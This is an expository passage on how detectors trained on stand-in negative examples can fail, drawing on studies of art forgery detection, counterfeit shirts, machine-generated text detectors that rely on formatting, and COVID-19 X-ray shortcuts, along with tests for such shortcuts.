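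Hardness measures how close the proxies are to the genuine class, but the bound on the miss rate depends on how close they are to the adversary's output. Proxies can become more like genuine items without becoming more like forgeries in the respect that matters. Suppose the museum hires copyists whose brushwork matches the painter's in 90 per cent of copies, the same rate as in genuine works, and photographs 30 per cent of the copies in museum lighting. The best held-out score falls from 95 to 82.5 per cent, so these proxies are harder than the old ones. But brushwork no longer distinguishes them from genuine works, so the detector can learn to use only lighting. It still catches 5 per cent of forgeries, but its AUC against them drops from 0.64 to 0.5, so the museum can no longer fix it by moving the threshold.

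Hard proxies can still mislead a detector when the lighting is equal. Suppose the museum photographs copies the same way as genuine works, but its careful copyists reproduce the painter's typical brushwork in 95 per cent of their paintings, compared with 90 per cent of the painter's own. Typical brushwork is then slight evidence that a painting is a copy. The best held-out score is 52.5 per cent, barely above chance, so by that measure these are the hardest proxies of all. But real forgeries have typical brushwork less often than genuine works do, so the detector tends to rank them as more genuine than the painter's own work, with an AUC of 0.35.

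## Forged paintings: training with and without real forgeries

The museum in those examples is invented, but two studies of van Gogh's paintings made a similar comparison with real pictures. The experimenters trained some detectors with mostly or only other painters' work as negative examples, and others with more imitations and forgeries among the negatives. They then counted how many imitations each detector caught.

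### What goes into a contrast set

Researchers who authenticate art by computer call their negative examples the contrast set. *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues, 2024) includes three kinds of picture in this set. "Proxies" are paintings by other people in a similar style, such as members of the same movement or the artist's pupils and teachers. "Imitations" are copies, pictures deliberately painted in the artist's manner, and known forgeries. Synthetic images come from an image generator that imitates the artist.

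Under the earlier definition, all the synthetic images and most of the imitations are also proxy negatives, because nobody made them to deceive a buyer. The exceptions are pictures like the more than 30 fake van Goghs sold by Otto Wacker, a German dealer who faced fraud charges in 1932. Even these are outdated for a detector meant to catch today's forgers. Below, "other painters' works" refers to what the field calls proxies.

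### Van Gogh and his contemporaries

Schaerf and her two co-authors collected 654 images of authentic van Goghs. Their first contrast set had 600 works by other painters (114 by Cézanne) and only 69 imitations, including about 20 known forgeries. The detectors were image networks already trained on ordinary photographs. They divided each picture into square patches, scored every patch and averaged the scores. The researchers then removed all the works by other painters, added 68 imitations from auction archives, and trained again. They repeated each experiment 20 times, each with a new random split between training and test paintings.

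| Network | Negatives | Originals accepted | Other painters' works rejected | Imitations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB5 | Other painters and imitations | 95.4% | 97.5% | 52.7% ± 32 |
| Swin-Tiny | Other painters and imitations | 91.2% | 95.4% | 52.6% ± 21 |
| EfficientNetB5 | Imitations only | 95.6% | none in test | 73.2% ± 11 |
| Swin-Tiny | Imitations only | 87.5% | none in test | 84.2% ± 7.4 |

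The ± figures are standard deviations across the 20 runs, in percentage points.

With the first contrast set, EfficientNetB5 classified 92.5 per cent of all test paintings correctly, and the other networks scored between 87 and 90 per cent. These scores are high because other painters' works made up most of the negatives in the test. At the same error rates, EfficientNetB5 would be about 74 per cent accurate on a test with equal numbers of originals and imitations.

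In training, each imitation counted ten times as much as a work by another painter, so the 69 imitations together outweighed the other 600 pictures. The detectors still caught only about half of the imitations.

Several things besides the negatives changed when Swin-Tiny improved from 53 to 84 per cent, so the improvement does not directly measure the effect of using the wrong ones. The auction pictures went into both the test set and the training set, and they may be easier to recognise than the first 69. The training set shrank from about 520 images per class to 87. Swin-Tiny also accepted fewer originals, so part of its gain may come from a stricter threshold. EfficientNetB5 gives somewhat better evidence, because its detection rate for imitations rose by 20 percentage points while it accepted the same share of originals.

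The standard deviations are large partly because each test contained few imitations. Judging from the published accuracies, tests with the first contrast set had about eleven each, so a single painting would change the result by nine percentage points.

Newer research still reports the easier comparison. *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.8 per cent accuracy when the system is highly confident. *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?* (Pace, 2026) says the researchers tested it on 311 paintings attributed to Rembrandt and 1,014 by other artists. This result is useful for a picture that may be by one of those artists, but the van Gogh figures show that it may imply little about a picture painted to look like a Rembrandt.

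### Training without any forgeries

Ostmeyer and colleagues asked what happens when no forgeries of an artist's work are available, as is common for less famous painters. Their dataset contained 126 van Goghs, 212 works by other painters and 19 forgeries. Eleven of the forgeries were Wacker's and eight were by John Myatt, a former forger who now sells imitations openly.

They also generated 30 pictures with each of three methods. They gave Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, prompts such as "Post-impressionist painting of a young boy, by Vincent van Gogh". The other two methods used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that resemble its training images. The "raw" GAN was trained on about 10,000 portraits by many painters, and the "tuned" GAN was trained further on van Gogh's portraits alone.

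| Negatives besides other painters' works | Swin Base: forgeries caught | Swin Base: originals accepted | EfficientNet B0: forgeries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% ± 5.7 | 96.0% ± 1.4 | 24.1% ± 4.4 |
| Raw GAN images | 21.9% ± 6.3 | 96.5% ± 1.0 | 25.0% ± 4.4 |
| Tuned GAN images | 33.7% ± 6.2 | 95.9% ± 0.9 | 31.3% ± 3.7 |
| Stable Diffusion images | 66.0% ± 7.3 | 94.3% ± 1.7 | 53.5% ± 6.9 |
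| Real forgeries | 71.0% ± 4.6 | 96.0% ± 1.3 | 62.1% ± 7.2 |
| Real forgeries and Stable Diffusion images | 86.6% ± 4.4 | 96.0% ± 1.0 | 72.3% ± 4.5 |

A detector trained only on other painters' works missed nearly three quarters of the forgeries. Adding the Stable Diffusion images brought Swin Base's detection rate to 66 per cent, which is within the margin of error of the 71 per cent it reached with real forgeries. Ostmeyer and colleagues still recommend including real forgeries where any exist.

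The ± figures are 68 per cent ranges from ten random divisions of the pictures, and they probably make the results look more certain than they are. Each test contained only about three forgeries. Even if the 19 forgeries were a random sample of all van Gogh forgeries, the sample size alone would give a margin of about ten points around 71 per cent. But two men made all 19, and a random division usually leaves work by both in the training set. The 71 per cent therefore measures how well a detector recognises more work by forgers whose pictures it was trained on, and it might miss a third forger's work more often.

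### Why a generated picture can help

Training on synthetic images helped to catch forgeries, probably because the detector trained on other painters' works caught only 1.4 per cent of the Stable Diffusion images. It caught 89.5 per cent of the tuned GAN images. Training changes a network in proportion to its errors, so GAN images that the network already rejected could change it little. The Stable Diffusion images produced large errors because they had van Gogh's colours and subjects but were labelled as negatives.

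The ratio from the previous section shows how so few pictures can matter. Suppose that half of the patches from genuine van Goghs show his typical manner, compared with 0.5 per cent of patches from other painters' works. The manner then multiplies the ratio in favour of van Gogh by 100, and a detector will accept a forgery in that manner unless finer details count against it by more than 100 to 1. The Stable Diffusion images supplied about 3.4 per cent of the patches in the enlarged contrast set. If 90 per cent of those patches show the manner, its share among all negatives rises to about 3.5 per cent and the factor falls from 100 to 14, so the detector will reject the forgery if finer details count against it by more than 14 to 1.

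This account fits van Gogh better than the other two painters in the study. For Modigliani, the detector without synthetic training caught only 2.7 per cent of the tuned GAN images, so training on them should have helped a lot. Adding them raised the share of human forgeries caught only from 11.5 to 19.3 per cent, while adding Stable Diffusion images raised it to 22.1 per cent. Evidently, a synthetic picture that fools the detector helps only if it also shares with the forgeries some feature that sets them apart from the artist's work, and whether it does depends on the generator and the painter.

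### Which failure do the numbers show?

Ostmeyer and colleagues' detector missed 73 per cent of forgeries. It may rely on van Gogh's style, which forgers imitate, or on some incidental difference between the photographs of his paintings and those of other painters' works. The first explanation is more plausible because both sets of photographs came from the same public data set, whose makers took all the images from Wikimedia Commons and required the same minimum resolution. The photographs may still differ in less obvious ways.

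Unlike the imagined museum's brushwork detector, this one improved when trained on real forgeries. The share of forgeries it caught rose from 27 to 71 per cent, and it rejected no more originals than before. The images must have contained evidence of forgery that the detector hadn't learned to use from the other painters' works.

That evidence could be a forger's hesitant line or the way somebody photographed the forgeries. The patch counts give some reason to worry about photography. A large image yields 21 patches, a medium one 5 and a small one 1. The paper's totals imply that 122 of the 126 originals were large, but only 11 or 12 of the 19 forgeries were. A detector trained on the forgeries could therefore have learned to associate smaller images with forgery.

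Image size alone can't explain the gain from Stable Diffusion images, because the raw GAN images were also medium-sized and didn't help. The results for Raphael also count against size as an explanation. Ostmeyer and colleagues had 99 imitations of his work, and originals, imitations and other painters' works all averaged about 13 patches per image. Swin Base caught 0.9 per cent of the imitations when trained without any and 92.6 per cent when trained with them, although the share of originals it accepted fell from 96.2 to 80.4 per cent.

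The Raphael detector trained only against other painters did slightly worse than chance, accepting 99.1 per cent of the imitations but only 96.2 per cent of Raphael's own paintings. Perhaps a copy of a famous Raphael looks more typical of him than some of his lesser-known works do, and typicality was all this detector had learned to measure. Adding the Stable Diffusion images helped little, raising the share of imitations caught from 0.9 to 6.6 per cent.

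So the detectors seem to have failed mainly because they learned an artist's general manner instead of what separates the artist from people copying it. Using other painters' works as negative examples causes this problem even if every photograph comes from the same camera. Neither study tested whether differences in photography also contribute. Schaerf and her co-authors name resolution, lighting, camera type and compression as possible sources of distortion, and leave methods that don't depend on them to future work. The auction archives they used are a particular concern because these supplied half of the imitations in the second contrast set but none of the originals.

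In *Detection of forgery in paintings using supervised learning*, Polatkan, Jafarpour and colleagues (2009) reexamined some successful early experiments and found that image sharpness correlated with authenticity, which may have inflated the results. Willke later chose a painting and its copy that were both on wood board and scanned the same way, to exclude differences in material and image quality.

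Boccuzzo, Meyer and Schaerf (2024) partly checked whether digital traces in the images affected their results in *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network to recognise the work of Wolfgang Beltracchi, a forger convicted in Germany, among paintings by eleven artists he had imitated. After noticing traces of digital encoding in the image patches, they tried blurring all the images slightly. The network's accuracy was 76.8 per cent without the blur and 77.4 per cent with it, not a significant difference. But these figures are averages over twelve painters, so they are weak evidence about Beltracchi in particular. His pictures came partly from his own website and a publication about his trial, while the other artists' works came from WikiArt, an online collection. Slight blurring wouldn't remove every trace of those sources.

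Another approach avoids photographs. Case Western Reserve University describes a study of two paintings by El Greco in which researchers scanned the height of the paint surface and trained a program on the relief maps. Lighting and camera colour don't affect these maps, though the scanner might introduce other differences.

### Disputed verdicts on Raphael and van Eyck

These questions now matter in practice because Art Recognition, a Swiss company, sells verdicts of this kind. Its founder, Carina Popovici, co-authored both van Gogh studies, and Schaerf worked there at the time. The studies' results give little support to training on other painters' works, but they favour the company's practice of adding imitations and synthetic images.

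In early 2023, researchers at the University of Bradford announced that the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child, was by Raphael. Their program had found a 95 per cent resemblance to the Madonna in his *Sistine Madonna*. Art Recognition then put the probability that the Tondo was not by Raphael at 85 per cent.

The Bradford program was a face-recognition network. Popovici points out in *Two A.I. Models Produced Different Results When Authenticating a Raphael Painting* that such a network learns to ignore differences between two pictures of the same face, including differences in how they were painted. A good copy of the *Sistine Madonna* should therefore score high too. Bradford's lead scientist, Hassan Ugail, told her that "there is a point here" and that his group had not tested known copies or Madonnas by other artists. This failure is more basic than training on poor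 stand-ins, because the program never learned to tell painters apart.

Bradford then built a second program closer to Art Recognition's. In *Raphael*, its account of the dispute, Art Recognition objects that this program used only 49 images and had no imitation Madonnas among its negatives. The company says its own set had more than 100 images and included fake Madonnas as well as imitations of other subjects. If that description is accurate, the objection is sound, because a program trained without imitation Madonnas can learn to classify a Raphaelesque Madonna as a Raphael. The company also published its Raphael data set so that others can check its claims.

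After training on imitations of Raphael, Swin Base rejected 93 per cent of them but also 20 per cent of his authentic works. It was therefore between four and five times as likely to reject an imitation as a real Raphael. If the commercial program performs about equally well, its verdict is moderate evidence against attributing the Tondo to Raphael, and an art historian with strong reasons for the attribution could reasonably still accept it.

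In February 2026 the company's program rejected two nearly identical panels of *Saint Francis of Assisi Receiving the Stigmata*, in Philadelphia and Turin, which museums attribute to Jan van Eyck. *AI on Van Eyck* (Busiakiewicz, 2026) quotes the results as "91% negative" and "86% negative". Tomorrow's World Today's *New Analysis Challenges Authenticity of Two Van Eyck Paintings* reports that the same program rated van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait* 89 per cent likely to be authentic. Popovici had expected the program to accept one Saint Francis and reject the other. The van Eyck scholar Till-Holger Borchert was also surprised, but thought the results supported the theory that both came from van Eyck's workshop. Digi24's *Autenticitatea picturilor lui Van Eyck, puse la îndoială de o analiză AI* reports critics' reply that a picture's condition and later restoration can affect an analysis of brushwork.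 Artnet News' *Van Eyck Attribution Dispute Pits Art Historians Against A.I. Firm* reports that a Belgian art historian rejected the company's claims.

To tell whether van Eyck or an assistant painted a panel, a detector needs paintings by his assistants as negative examples. Later copies and generated images would probably be poor stand-ins, since an assistant used the master's materials and worked under his supervision. Genuine examples are also scarce. Scholars universally accept fewer than 20 paintings as van Eyck's own, and Popovici wrote in 2023 that fewer than about 100 authentic images should usually "raise a red flag". The *Arnolfini Portrait* would be a fair test only if the company had left it out of training, but with so few pictures, leaving out a major one takes away data the detector needs.

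*Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, Holland's 2026 article for CNN, gives more detail about the company's negatives. Popovici told Holland that the two training sets need a "high degree of similarity". The negatives may include known forgeries, works by students and followers, and generated images, and both sets have a comparable balance of portraits, landscapes and other subjects. Developers also add copies of each image that mimic different lighting. These steps address both kinds of failure, at least in part. Balancing the subjects stops the detector from using subject matter, and varying the lighting makes it harder to use brightness. Neither step removes a difference in sharpness or compression. Asked how the models reach their conclusions, Popovici said, "We can speculate, but we don't really, really know for sure."

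She also told Holland that her models had classified all the Beltracchi paintings she tried as fake, with high probabilities. That would be impressive if the training sets contained none of his work and the same models accepted most originals, but the article establishes neither. The art historian Sharon Hecker objects that outsiders can't replicate a study without the company's models and data.

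The percentages are easy to misread because they depend on which pictures the developer put in the two training sets and how many of each. The pictures that owners send in may be very different. Jane Kallir, an expert on Egon Schiele, writes in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* (2026) that her institute receives over 100 submissions a year and that about 95 per cent are fakes, forgeries or misattributions. If these were all as hard to catch as the van Gogh forgeries, a detector that accepts 96 per cent of originals and catches 71 per cent of forgeries would accept about 5 genuine works and 28 others from 100 such submissions. Its rejections would almost always be right, but only one in seven accepted pictures would be genuine. Kallir says that most of the fakes she sees are easy to recognise, so the real proportion should be higher.

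### Counterfeit polo shirts

A clothing brand can collect thousands of counterfeits to train a detector on, far more than the few forgeries available to museums. In *Deep neural network-based detection of counterfeit products from smartphone images*, Garcia-Cotte, Mellouli and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise fake Lacoste polo shirts from a photograph of the crocodile emblem. Their best network left 3.06 per cent of the images unclassified and was 99.71 per cent accurate on the rest. Most of the team worked for Cypheme, which developed the system.

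The negatives here are real counterfeits, including very careful "super fakes". Lacoste supplied them along with genuine shirts, and the team photographed both with various phones in varied lighting. This is a much better design than training on other brands' shirts, because the fakes come from the adversary and the photography need not differ between the classes. The team also added photographs that customs officers had sent to Lacoste to be checked. If officers mostly send shirts that turn out to be fake, the detector could learn to treat the look of a customs photograph as a sign of a fake, and the paper gives no breakdown that would rule this out.

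An accuracy of 99.71 per cent on 1,702 test images means about five errors. The paper doesn't give the number of fakes among those images or separate error rates for fake and genuine shirts. If all five errors were missed fakes, the miss rate would be about 0.6 per cent if half the images showed fakes, but 10 per cent if only 50 did. The team ran its final test at a Lacoste facility for online returns, where most shirts were probably genuine, although it isn't clear that all 1,702 images came from there.

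It is also unclear whether photographs of the same shirt could appear in both the training and test sets, which would let the network recognise individual garments. The team compared nine networks on the test images and reported the best one at the rejection rate that gave the highest accuracy, so the published accuracy is probably somewhat too high. It also applies only to the counterfeits of that time. If counterfeiters improved their stitching, the training set would become outdated, and the team plans to retrain the network on newly classified images as this happens.

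## How to test whether a detector relies on an incidental difference

Neither van Gogh study tested whether its detectors used differences between the photographs. Such tests can support three different claims: that the training data contain an incidental feature that separates the classes, that a given detector uses this feature, or that the detector misses the real adversary's items. In the voice studies, the network given only the length of the opening pause showed that the pause separated the classes, but not that any full detector used it. Trimming the silence from the test recordings showed that one detector used it. No fraudster made those recordings, so neither result measured how many fraudulent calls the detector would miss.

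### A content-free probe for text

The network that measured only the pause is a content-free probe, a simple classifier that developers train on their own data set but restrict to superficial features. If the probe separates the classes well, a detector trained on the same data could score well from those features alone.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, built such a probe for scientific writing. They took ten data sets from six published resources, each with human documents and documents that a language model had written from a title or prompt. They computed 27 features for each document, including its length, its average word length and its rates of commas, digits, capitals and line breaks, but none that identified particular words. They then fitted a logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the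 features, and tested it on documents held out of training.

They report the results as macro-F1. For one class, F1 combines precision (the share of documents put in the class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's documents that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. If the classes are equal in size, random guessing scores 0.5 and a classifier that puts every document in the same class scores 0.333.

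The content-free probe scored between 0.833 and 0.997 on the ten sets. On the three sets of abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, it scored at least 0.951, while the best of three ordinary detectors scored 0.868.

The explanation is that the human abstracts still had the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the language models had returned each abstract as one unbroken block. In two of the sets, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2 per cent of the machine-written ones. On one of these sets, the rule "human if it contains a double space" is about 99 per cent accurate. A later set in the same series no longer has the difference in double spaces, but 91 per cent of its human abstracts contain line breaks, compared with 26 per cent of its machine-written ones.

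A high score doesn't always mean the data are faulty. On three other sets of abstracts the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.94, although the formatting of the two classes hardly differed. It relied mainly on average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference between human and machine prose. That seems fair, although all the machine text in those sets came from ChatGPT, and other models may write differently. To find out how much the scores depended on formatting, they gave all documents the same formatting and ran the probe again. Its score on the arXiv sets fell to between 0.729 and 0.752, but on the other seven sets it fell by at most 0.027. A developer therefore needs the results for individual features as well as the total, and still has to decide which features are incidental.

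A low score on a content-free probe does not rule out incidental differences either, because the probe covers only the features its designer thought of. The same limit applies to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, which tested collections of chest X-rays with classifiers that each detect one named cue. If the sharpness classifier can separate patients with COVID-19 from patients without it, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that collection. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public data set from computer scientists, and none in three sets curated by medical professionals. All four sets may still contain differences that the tests did not cover.

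A detector may be unable to use even a very strong cue, because its tokeniser, which cuts text into units for the model, can remove it. The tokeniser of one common model, DeBERTa, discards line breaks and repeated spaces, while RoBERTa's keeps them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on the arXiv sets. On test documents from the same set, RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 and DeBERTa scored between 0.687 and 0.773. But RoBERTa scored 0.333 on the four sets whose classes have similar formatting or come from different sources than the arXiv sets, which means it put every document in the same class. A developer who compared only the arXiv scores would choose RoBERTa.

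### Covering up the subject

The superficial features of an image are harder to list, but an experimenter can cover the part that matters and see whether a classifier still succeeds. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) did this early in the pandemic in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. Several groups had reported that networks could diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays with over 90 per cent accuracy. In most of these studies, all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and the others from elsewhere.

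Maguolo and Nanni covered the centre of each image in four collections with a black square, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained a network to identify which collection an image came from. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. The network could hardly have used signs of disease, so the borders of the images must differ between collections. A COVID-19 detector trained on the merged data could therefore have scored well by recognising the source. But this doesn't prove that the published detectors did so, because Maguolo and Nanni trained a new network on the covered images.

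To find out what an existing detector relies on, an experimenter has to test it on partly covered images without retraining it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained some networks on covered images and others on whole images, using X-rays from a Spanish hospital and five chest conditions. Networks trained and tested on images without the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Networks trained on whole images also did better on images without the lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. Only the second result suggests that a detector trained in the normal way relies on what is outside the lungs.

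An X-ray image with the lungs covered may still show medical evidence, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to examine some of the covered images, and he found only 2 of the 35 cases. The images therefore held little that a doctor could use, though they may still have contained real signs of disease that people can't see. Sourget and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on only each patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam, and it had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition. Networks that can infer these facts from the edges of an image could owe part of their success to them.

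The same study shows how a detector can pass this test and still use a shortcut. Doctors recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, partly from the proportions of the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks that saw eye photographs without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, while networks that saw the whole photograph reached 0.68, as one would expect from a sound detector. But when the experimenters enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one class of images, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1. It apparently used the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself, and covering the disc can't reveal that shortcut.

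Covering also helps little when the relevant evidence is spread over the whole item, as brushwork is in a painting. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) proposes other techniques for images whose background can't be isolated.

### Reformatting a text without changing its words

A more direct way to test a finished detector is a counterfactual edit, which changes one incidental feature, leaves the target property alone, and shows whether the detector's score moves. Voznyuk and Grabovoy designed one for the formatting of text. For each data set, it works as follows:

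1. Measure the formatting of the human documents, including their line lengths, double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes, and do the same for the machine-written documents.
2. Take a machine-written document and strip its formatting, so that it becomes one block with single spaces and plain punctuation.
3. Impose the typical human formatting on the stripped text.
4. Make a second version, the placebo, by imposing the typical machine formatting instead.
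5. Check that all versions contain the same letters and digits in the same order.
6. Run the detector on the versions and compare the results.

The placebo is needed because a detector might react to any reformatting. Only the difference between the detector's responses to the two versions is evidence that it uses the human style of formatting.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy compute two measures from this. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) covers only the machine-written documents that the detector had caught in their original form. After subtracting the placebo, it is

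ARS = share accepted as human in human formatting − share accepted as human in machine formatting

The other measure is the mean score drop, which covers all machine-written documents, including those the detector had missed. If s is the suspicion score, it is

mean score drop = average of [s(machine formatting) − s(human formatting)]

The ARS and the mean score drop can differ a lot. A weak detector mainly catches the documents that look most machine-like, possibly because of their formatting, and human formatting changes these documents most. The ARS may therefore exaggerate the effect, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat the mean score drop as their main result.

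They applied the test to three public detectors, none of them trained on these data sets. One was released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. OpenAI made another to recognise text from its early model GPT-2. The third, RADAR, was trained in competition with a program that paraphrases machine text. The table gives the range of results on the three arXiv sets, each of which has 500 machine-written documents.

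| Detector | Machine documents caught before editing | Correct decisions reversed (ARS) | Mean score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The paper's abstract gives a different figure, saying that reformatting reverses "20-27%" of a public detector's correct decisions. This seems to be a mistake. In the body of the paper, reformatting reverses 42 to 58 per cent of them and lowers the score by 0.20 to 0.27 on average, so the abstract probably mislabels the score drop as the share of decisions reversed. The figure can't be the reversed share of all machine-written documents either, because the HC3 detector caught fewer than half of them before reformatting, so that share would be between 14 and 21 per cent.

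RADAR's results show why the ARS should be read alongside the other measure. Human formatting reversed up to 18 per cent of RADAR's few correct decisions but barely changed its average score.

One of the ten data sets, a set of paper introductions, provides a useful check because the cue is reversed, with line breaks in 24 per cent of the machine-written texts and none of the human ones. The measures should be positive here too if they were positive elsewhere only because of which documents the detector had caught. They should be negative if the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, because the "machine" formatting now has the line breaks. Both were negative, with an ARS of −0.34 and a mean score drop of −0.17. Machine formatting reversed 42 per cent of the detector's correct decisions, and human formatting only 8 per cent. On a set whose classes have the same formatting,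 the mean score drop was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Together these results are strong evidence that the HC3 detector uses line breaks.

The effect goes only one way. When the experimenters gave human documents the machine formatting, no detector changed more than 2 per cent of its correct decisions. So a student could get more machine-written text past the HC3 detector by adding line breaks to it, but an honest writer who pastes in an unbroken paragraph runs little extra risk of being flagged.

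The content-free probe is a quick test of the data, and across the ten sets its score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's ARS. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the sets were independent, because six of them descend from the same resource and share some of their human texts. The probe's score did not predict how much worse detectors trained on one set would do on the others (the correlation was −0.16). A data set can therefore be easy to exploit without being unusually bad to train on, perhaps because detectors trained on the cleaner sets fail elsewhere for other reasons.

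Removing the cue did help on the arXiv sets, though. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the formatting before training, RoBERTa's average score on the four sets where it had failed completely rose from 0.333 to 0.652. Over all ten sets, the gap between its score on its own set and its score on the others shrank from 0.32 to 0.22. Most of the narrowing came from a 0.074 drop in the score on its own set, while the score on the others rose by only 0.030. They also tried keeping the formatting and giving less weight to documents that the content-free probe classified easily. This made RoBERTa slightly worse on other sets than no correction. The probe classified almost every document in the arXiv sets easily, so almost none kept enough weight for RoBERTa to learn from.

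### Bias and lack of robustness in image detectors

Reformatting a text leaves its words unchanged, but similar edits to an image, such as compressing or resizing it, can erase the faint traces by which a detector recognises a generator. A detector that gets worse on compressed images may have learned that compression is typical of one class, or it may have lost the traces it relies on. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) distinguishes the two by the direction in which the detector's scores move.

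Let s(x) be the suspicion score of an image x, between 0 and 1. The score shift of an edit is

shift(x) = s(edited x) − s(x)

The experimenter averages this over real images to get R, and over fakes to get F. If both are near zero, the edit has little effect on the detector. If R is positive and F is negative by a similar amount, the scores have moved towards the middle. The detector has become less certain, which is a lack of robustness, but it doesn't favour either class. If R + F is far from zero, the edit pushes scores towards one class overall, and Ricker and colleagues call the detector biased. To summarise an edit, they average |R + F| over all strengths of the edit, which gives a number from 0 to 2.

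They showed this by training the same kind of classifier three times on 800 photographs and 800 generated images of matching scenes, varying only the JPEG compression.

| Compression in training | Photographs (average R) | Fakes (average F) | Average of \|R + F\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random strengths | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Fakes only | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

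The detector trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes gave any image a much lower suspicion score once it was compressed. The detector trained on uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes gave compressed images higher scores. A standard robustness test, which compresses all the test images equally and measures accuracy, would produce similar results for these two detectors, although they make opposite mistakes. Compressing the test photographs and fakes by different amounts reveals the difference. The accuracy of these two detectors then varies strongly between combinations, while that of a detector that does not rely on compression stays high in all of them.

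A lopsided shift doesn't prove that the training images were unbalanced, however. Suppose a detector looks for a generator's traces and accepts as real any image in which it finds none. Compression erases the traces, so the fakes shift towards "real" while the photographs stay where they were. R + F is then far from zero, even though the detector has learned the right evidence. The separate columns help to recognise such a case. In the second row of the table, the photographs' scores fell too, and lost generator traces can't explain that because photographs have none.

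Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors on 1,000 photographs and on images that several generators made from descriptions of those photographs. Their results for JPEG compression follow.

| Detector | Photographs (average R) | Fakes (average F) | Average of \|R + F\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
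| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE's row is almost the same as that of the detector deliberately trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. AIDE's average score for the original photographs fell by 0.547 under compression, so it must have been at least that high beforehand, and AIDE probably classified many of them as fake. This would explain why its average accuracy rose under compression. A test that measured only accuracy would have recorded an improvement, although AIDE's verdict on an image depended largely on how compressed it was.

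Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE reacts this way because it uses fine detail, which JPEG compression reduces. That would explain the photographs' scores only if AIDE treats fine detail in general as a sign that an image is generated. They explain SPAI's behavior the same way and say its scores also fall with compression, but in these figures only the scores of fakes fell, while those of photographs rose slightly.

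The overall number uses absolute values because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. For RINE and UnivFD, the average shifts for photographs and fakes nearly cancel, but the overall number is 0.15 because the detectors favour different classes at different compression strengths. For example, mild compression makes UnivFD more likely to label an image real, while very strong compression makes it more likely to label an image fake.

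Every detector was biased for at least one of the six edits that the researchers tried. Rotation affected all the detectors, and turning images grey made RINE and SPAI more likely to accept fakes as real. B-Free, whose developers had tried to remove such biases, was the least sensitive to JPEG compression in this test, but it was more sensitive to it on a second pair of data sets.

The test can find a bias as large as AIDE's with few images. With 50 images per generator, the estimate was 1.13, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.01 to 1.24. But the edit must leave the target property unchanged. Changing a picture's subject from a cat to a bridge means making a new picture, so the test can't show whether a detector relies on subject matter.

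### Accuracy by origin

A simpler check is to calculate the miss rate separately for each kind of negative, which requires only a record of where each test item came from. The overall miss rate is an average weighted by how many of each kind the developer happened to collect, so it can hide a weakness on one kind. Separate rates revealed such a weakness in the van Gogh detectors that rejected nearly all the other painters' works but only about half of the imitations.

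The same breakdown is also useful for genuine items, because an average over all genuine recordings would have partly hidden the voice detectors' poor performance on an unfamiliar corpus.

But items from different origins usually differ in many ways, so the breakdown shows which groups a detector fails on but not why. The van Gogh imitations, for example, may have differed from the other paintings in how they were photographed as well as in style. With enough items, a developer can break the results down further, for instance by comparing imitations and originals photographed with the same camera, but that study had too few imitations per test to do this. And if all the negatives are proxies, every group of negatives in the breakdown will consist of proxies too.

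### Tests on other collections

A shortcut by definition fails on data collected differently, so one test is to try the detector on another collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way recent COVID-19 studies had. The positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific publications and the negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks lost half the predictive performance they had shown on held-out images when tested on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

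Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images and badly on the other collection. The experimenters had expected better results because both classes came from the same region and the same research team had published them. The networks failed perhaps because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in a different period.

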